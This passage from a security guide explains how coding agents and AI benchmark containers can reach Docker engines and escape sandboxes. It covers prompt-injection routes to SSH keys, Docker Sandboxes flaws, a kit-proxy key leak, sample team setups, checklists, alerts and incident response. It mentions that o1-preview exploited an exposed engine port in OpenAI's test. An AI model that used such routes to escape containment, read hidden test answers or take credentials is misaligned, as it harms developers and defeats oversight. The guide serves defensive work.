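Access to other systems also crosses the boundary. By default, Docker Sandboxes lets programs in the virtual machine use the developer's SSH agent, which holds SSH keys and proves the developer's identity to other machines. The keys stay on the host, but a prompt injection could lead the coding agent to log in to another machine with them if the network rules allow the connection. Many agents also share a store of skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts, and an agent that can write to the store can influence other sandboxes. Docker's overview describes the store as read-only by default in one passage and as writable in another.

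Flaws in these connections have weakened the boundary several times. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list compiled from official records, contains 12 vulnerabilities for 2026 up to mid-November, with an average severity of 6.6 out of 10. One of them is in a shared library for unpacking archives. Most of the others involve files, network traffic or credentials that pass between the sandbox and the host:

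- **File sharing on macOS.** CVE-2026-77179, rated 9.4, let a malicious program in the virtual machine leave the shared directory and read or change other files on the Mac.
- **Connections to sockets.** CVE-2026-79994, rated 8.7, affected a relay that was supposed to reach only sockets inside the shared directory. A program could trick it into connecting to other sockets on the host. The record does not mention the engine socket, but a relay that can reach any socket could potentially reach that one too.
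- **Git settings.** With CVE-2026-121614, an agent with direct access to a repository could change its Git settings so that a program ran on the host when the user later fetched work from a sandbox in clone mode.
- **Read-only folders.** INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how a folder that the user had shared as read-only remained writable through another path.
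- **Network rules.** According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the product did not apply its list of approved addresses to name lookups, so a program could send data out by hiding it in the names it looked up.

An agent in a container with the host's socket mounted can escape without exploiting a flaw, whereas Docker can fix each of the flaws in the 12 Docker Sandboxes records with an update. The number of records therefore does not make Docker Sandboxes worse than such a container. None of the records describes an escape through the virtual machine's processor or memory. The flaws were in features that make the virtual machine convenient to use, and a sandbox that shares fewer files and connections avoids some of them.

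### The credential flaw fixed in November 2026

Docker Sandboxes is also designed to keep API keys away from the agent. The keys stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests to services such as OpenAI or GitHub. A program inside the virtual machine can use a key this way but cannot read it.

CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in how Docker handled kits, undermined this protection. Kits are packages that configure an agent, and third parties can publish them. When a developer approves a kit, Docker records the addresses that may receive the developer's keys. But on later runs, the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not where the request was going. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), a malicious update to a kit could set an attacker's server as the destination, and Docker would send the real key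 there without asking the developer again.

The proxy acted as a confused deputy, using the developer's keys on behalf of whoever had updated the kit. The attacker therefore did not need to escape from the virtual machine or reach an engine.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service, PCQuest reported. It affected 13 services and every version from 0.43.0 until Docker released 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The new version checks the approved destinations each time. Docker now treats an approval that lists no destination as missing, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report.

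A thief can run up charges with a stolen key for an AI service, and a stolen GitHub key may expose private source code. The published findings do not confirm widespread theft, but an affected team may be unable to tell whether it lost a key, because Docker's logs recorded only that the sandbox had allowed the connection, not that the proxy had added a key. A team that ran updated third-party kits on an affected version therefore has good reason to replace its keys even if its logs look normal.

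## How can a team check its own setup?

A team can check each machine that runs containers by asking four questions:

1. Which processes can reach an engine API?
2. Which engine answers them?
3. What rights does that engine have, and which host folders can it share?
4. What untrusted text or code reaches those processes?

A machine is exposed if untrusted text or code can influence a process that can reach a container engine, and that engine can harm something the team values. The team can fix this by removing any one of the three conditions, which are the untrusted influence, the process's access to the engine, and the engine's ability to do harm.

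The team in the following example is invented. Its six developers build a web application and an open-source library, and they use a coding agent every day.

### The laptop

One developer runs a coding agent on a Mac with Docker Desktop. The agent's commands run in a process sandbox that blocks access to the engine socket. But the agent has to start the web application and its database, so the developer has excluded Docker Compose commands from the sandbox.

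The developer's terminal, editor and local tool servers can reach the engine, as can the excluded Compose commands. The agent can edit the file that specifies what those commands mount. The engine runs in Docker Desktop's virtual machine and responds to API requests. It has root rights there and can change files in the developer's home directory, which Docker Desktop shares with the virtual machine. The agent reads bug reports and installs packages written by strangers.

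The laptop is exposed because a prompt injection in a bug report could lead the agent to mount the home directory and copy the developer's SSH keys. The smallest fix is to remove the exclusion and have the developer run Compose after reading any changes to the Compose file. Sharing only the project folder would protect the keys, but the agent could still reach the developer's other containers and get around the sandbox's network limits.

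### The dev container

On a Linux workstation, a dev container has the host's engine socket mounted so that tests can start a database. An AI agent works unattended inside the container.

The agent, the test code and the package installation scripts can all open the socket. It connects to the workstation's own engine, which runs as root and can mount any directory. The agent reads web pages, and the project downloads hundreds of packages.

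Anyone who controls the agent or one of those packages can therefore control the workstation. The smallest fix is to delete the socket mount from the dev container's settings and recreate the container, because an existing container keeps its old mounts. Making the mount read-only would not help. The developer can start the database in a separate container and let the tests connect to it over the network, so the agent no longer needs an engine. The team should also review changes to the `.devcontainer` directory, where the agent could put the mount back.

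### The build server

The shared build server mounts its engine socket in every job. It runs jobs for all the team's projects, including jobs for changes that strangers propose to the open-source library. The engine runs as root, and the server holds the key the team uses to publish its software.

This is the team's most serious exposure, because a stranger could take over the server and add malicious code to software that customers install. Running Docker-in-Docker on the same server would not fix this, since its privileged containers also give access to the host. The team should run each job in a virtual machine with a private engine, delete the machine afterwards, and give the publishing key only to release jobs that run reviewed code. Until that is ready, the team can require a developer to read a stranger's change before the server runs it.

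### The benchmark machine

A test harness starts one container for each AI benchmark task. No task container is privileged or has the socket mounted, so a search for those settings finds nothing wrong.

A researcher once opened the Docker engine's network port to start test runs from a laptop. The port requires no certificate. A firewall blocks other machines, but the task containers, which run untrusted code written by the model being tested, can still reach the port over Docker's internal network. The engine runs as root on a host that stores hidden test answers and keys for several AI services.

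This machine has the kind of mistake that o1-preview exploited in OpenAI's test. The smallest fix is to close the port. The harness can use the local socket, and the researcher can connect over SSH. Only the harness then has access to the engine, which removes the exposure as long as the model's output cannot change the container settings. A flaw in the kernel could still let a model escape, so a team that tests a model's hacking skills should run the whole setup in a virtual machine.

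### What the official checklists cover

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a widely used list of recommended Docker settings, the CIS Docker Benchmark. CIS's *Docker* page offers version 1.8.0 as a free PDF for non-commercial use. The numbers in this table come from version 1.7.0, which CIS (2024) tested with Docker Engine 26.1.4 on Linux.

| Where to look | What to look for | CIS 1.7.0 |
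|---|---|---|
| The `docker` group | Accounts that run agents, build jobs or other untrusted code | 1.1.2 |
| The engine's startup settings | A network port that does not require client certificates | 2.7 |
| The engine socket | An owner other than root, a group other than `docker`, or access for all users | 3.15, 3.16 |
| Each container's settings | Privileged mode, sensitive host directories, the host's network or process list, or the engine socket | 5.5, 5.6, 5.10, 5.16, 5.32 |
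| The agent's settings | Excluded commands, permitted sockets, network access and local tool servers | None |

OWASP's *Container security*, a checklist from a volunteer community for software security, covers most of the same Docker settings. It also advises teams to send the engine's logs to a central monitoring system. Neither list covers coding agents, so a team has to add its own checks for them.

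A good score on these lists can be misleading. CIS marks the checks on the socket's owner and permissions as automated, but it marks those on group membership, certificates, privileged containers and socket mounts as manual, meaning a person has to do at least part of the work. The invented workstation would pass both automated socket checks even though its dev container gives an agent control of the host.

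The benchmark's list of sensitive directories includes `/`, `/etc` and `/usr`, but not `/run` or `/var/run`, where the engine socket usually is. A container that mounts either `/run` or `/var/run` gets the socket too, even though the socket's name doesn't appear in the container's settings. The list also leaves out home directories, which hold the most valuable files on many developers' computers.

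The engine socket, `docker.sock`, can be confused with `docker.socket`, a settings file that systemd uses to create the socket. Both checklists give separate permissions for each. On Windows, the engine uses a named pipe called `docker_engine`. STIG Viewer (2024), which reproduces the US military's configuration rules, notes that containers get neither the pipe nor the Linux socket by default.

Docker provides a free script, Docker Bench for Security, that automates dozens of checks. It follows version 1.6.0 of the CIS benchmark, which is no longer the current version. Docker also labels some of its images as CIS-compliant, but says the label covers only the image and the instructions for building it. A container made from such an image can still be privileged or have the engine socket mounted.

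The benchmark also understates the disruption some fixes cause. Its entry on socket mounts, reproduced in Tenable's *5.32 Ensure that the Docker socket is not mounted inside any containers*, lists the impact of removing them as "None", but tools such as Portainer and Traefik would stop working properly. A team that expects no disruption may put the mount back as soon as a tool fails.

### Checking what is actually reachable

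Configuration files are the easiest place to start. The team can search its Docker Compose files, dev container settings, Kubernetes manifests and build server settings for the Docker, containerd and Podman sockets, and for any directory that contains one.

The files may not match what is running, so the team should also query each engine for the settings of its existing containers. Most of the CIS checks include stopped containers, which can start again with the same mounts and privileges. A single check will still miss a test container that exists for only a few seconds. It can also query the wrong engine, because the `DOCKER_HOST` environment variable can direct the Docker client to another machine.

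The team should check group membership for the accounts that run build jobs and background services, as well as for people. It also has to check for old login sessions, since a user who has left the group keeps its access in them.

A list of listening ports shows where an engine accepts connections, but not what can reach it. The team should try each port from another machine and from inside an ordinary container, because a firewall may block connections from only one of them. Podman's socket needs a separate check, since systemd can listen on it even when no Podman process is running.

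The most direct way to test an agent's sandbox is to run a command inside it that sends the container engine a harmless request, such as asking for its version. If the engine responds, the agent has access to it. An error saying that the `docker` program is missing doesn't prove that the engine is unreachable, because other programs can send the same request. The team should repeat the test after updating the agent or changing its network settings, and should separately test tool servers and any commands excluded from the sandbox.

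### Which engine events deserve an alert

Docker Engine reports an event when a client creates, starts or changes a container, or runs a command inside one. In Docker's sample output, creation events show the container's name and image but not its privileges or host mounts. A monitoring program therefore has to look up those settings before the container disappears. A query for past events returns only the last 256, so the program also has to save events as they occur.

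MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, suggests which events to look for. MITRE's *Behavior-chain detection for T1610 Deploy Container across Docker & Kubernetes control/node planes* (2025) lists these warning signs:

- privileged mode or powerful added capabilities
- access to the host's network or process list
- a mount of a sensitive host directory or the engine socket
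- an image or user account that is not on the team's approved list

MITRE lets each team choose how many of these signs trigger an alert. A mount of the host's root directory or engine socket should trigger one by itself. The team should also watch for commands run in an existing privileged container.

Ready-made detection rules may cover less than a team would expect from their names. Elastic's *Privileged Container Creation with Host Directory Mount*, a rule for the company's monitoring software, matches a `docker` command that starts a privileged container with the host's root directory mounted. It misses requests that other programs, including many test libraries, send straight to the engine. It also misses unprivileged containers with the same mount, which can change the host's files too.

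Falco, an open-source tool that monitors system calls, has a rule for privileged containers, but its *Default Rules* shows that a standard installation does not load it. The rule has the low priority "INFO", and Falco describes it mainly as a way to keep a record. A team that installs Falco and receives no alerts may wrongly conclude that it has no privileged containers.

### Why alerts come late and are often false

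An alert cannot prevent the first harmful action, because the engine reports a new container only after accepting the request. A program can copy an SSH key in less than a second, while Elastic's rule runs every five minutes. To stop the request, a team needs either a control that acts before the engine does, such as a filtering proxy, or a setup in which the agent cannot reach the engine.

Normal development also produces the same events as an attack. CIS gives Docker-in-Docker as a legitimate use of privileged mode, and Elastic notes that administrators may mount the host's root directory during repairs or upgrades. Elastic's rule exempts two products that do this, including Harbor, a registry for container images.

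Suppose a team's build server starts 60 privileged containers a day, 250 days a year. A rule that reports every one would produce 15,000 alerts a year. The developers would probably stop reading them, and could then miss a real attack.

Lists of approved accounts and images reduce the number of alerts, but they help least where untrusted code runs under a trusted account. A malicious build job uses the same account as a harmless one, and a misled AI agent uses the developer's account. Attackers can also use an approved image, as Kinsing's operators did when they ran an ordinary Ubuntu container.

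Alerts are more useful when no legitimate job uses risky settings. If the team moves its build jobs into separate virtual machines, no privileged container should start on the build server itself, so any that does deserves immediate attention. The benchmark machine is also easy to monitor, because its harness always creates containers with the same few settings.

Logs help a team work out what happened. Linux does not record activity around the engine and its files by default. CIS recommends turning this recording on, but warns that the logs can become large. The team should send the logs to another machine, out of an attacker's reach.

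### What to do after finding an exposure

The team should first close the route by removing a mount, closing a port or changing an agent's settings. If there are signs of an attack, it should also disconnect the machine from the network. A container an attacker has already created can keep running after the route is closed, so the team has to look for unfamiliar containers and stop them.

A team that finds a suspicious container should save the container's settings, its files and the host's logs before removing it, because removal deletes the files the container wrote. Elastic's response guide, which the company drafted with generative AI and then reviewed, lists removing the container before preserving evidence.

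The next step depends on what ran while the route was open. If only reviewed code and trusted people could use it, closing it may be enough. If untrusted code ran, or an agent with access to the route read text from strangers, the team should treat every credential the engine could reach as stolen. These include the SSH keys, cloud keys and saved passwords in the home directory on the invented laptop, and the publishing key and every project's passwords on the build server.

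After closing the route, the team should replace these credentials from a clean machine, since an attacker could otherwise steal the new ones too. It also has to revoke the old ones, because creating a new key does not always disable the previous one. The logs of cloud services and code platforms may show whether anyone used a stolen key.

If the team cannot rule out misuse, it should erase the host and rebuild it from trusted sources. Elastic recommends considering this when a suspicious container had the host's root directory mounted, or when someone has changed user accounts or startup services. A clean malware scan does not rule out misuse, because an attacker with root access can alter the scanner and the logs.

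Many teams will not have logs that go back far enough to show whether anyone attacked through the exposed API. If the API was exposed for a long time but there are no signs of an attack, the hypothetical team could replace its credentials at once and rebuild its machines in order of importance, starting with the build server. It should also rebuild any software that the server produced while the API was exposed, because customers may already have installed a tampered version.

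If an attacker had changed a startup script in the laptop's home directory, deleting Docker Desktop's virtual machine would not remove the change. The team should discard the affected scores from the benchmark machine and rerun the tests, because a model with access to the engine could have read the answers.
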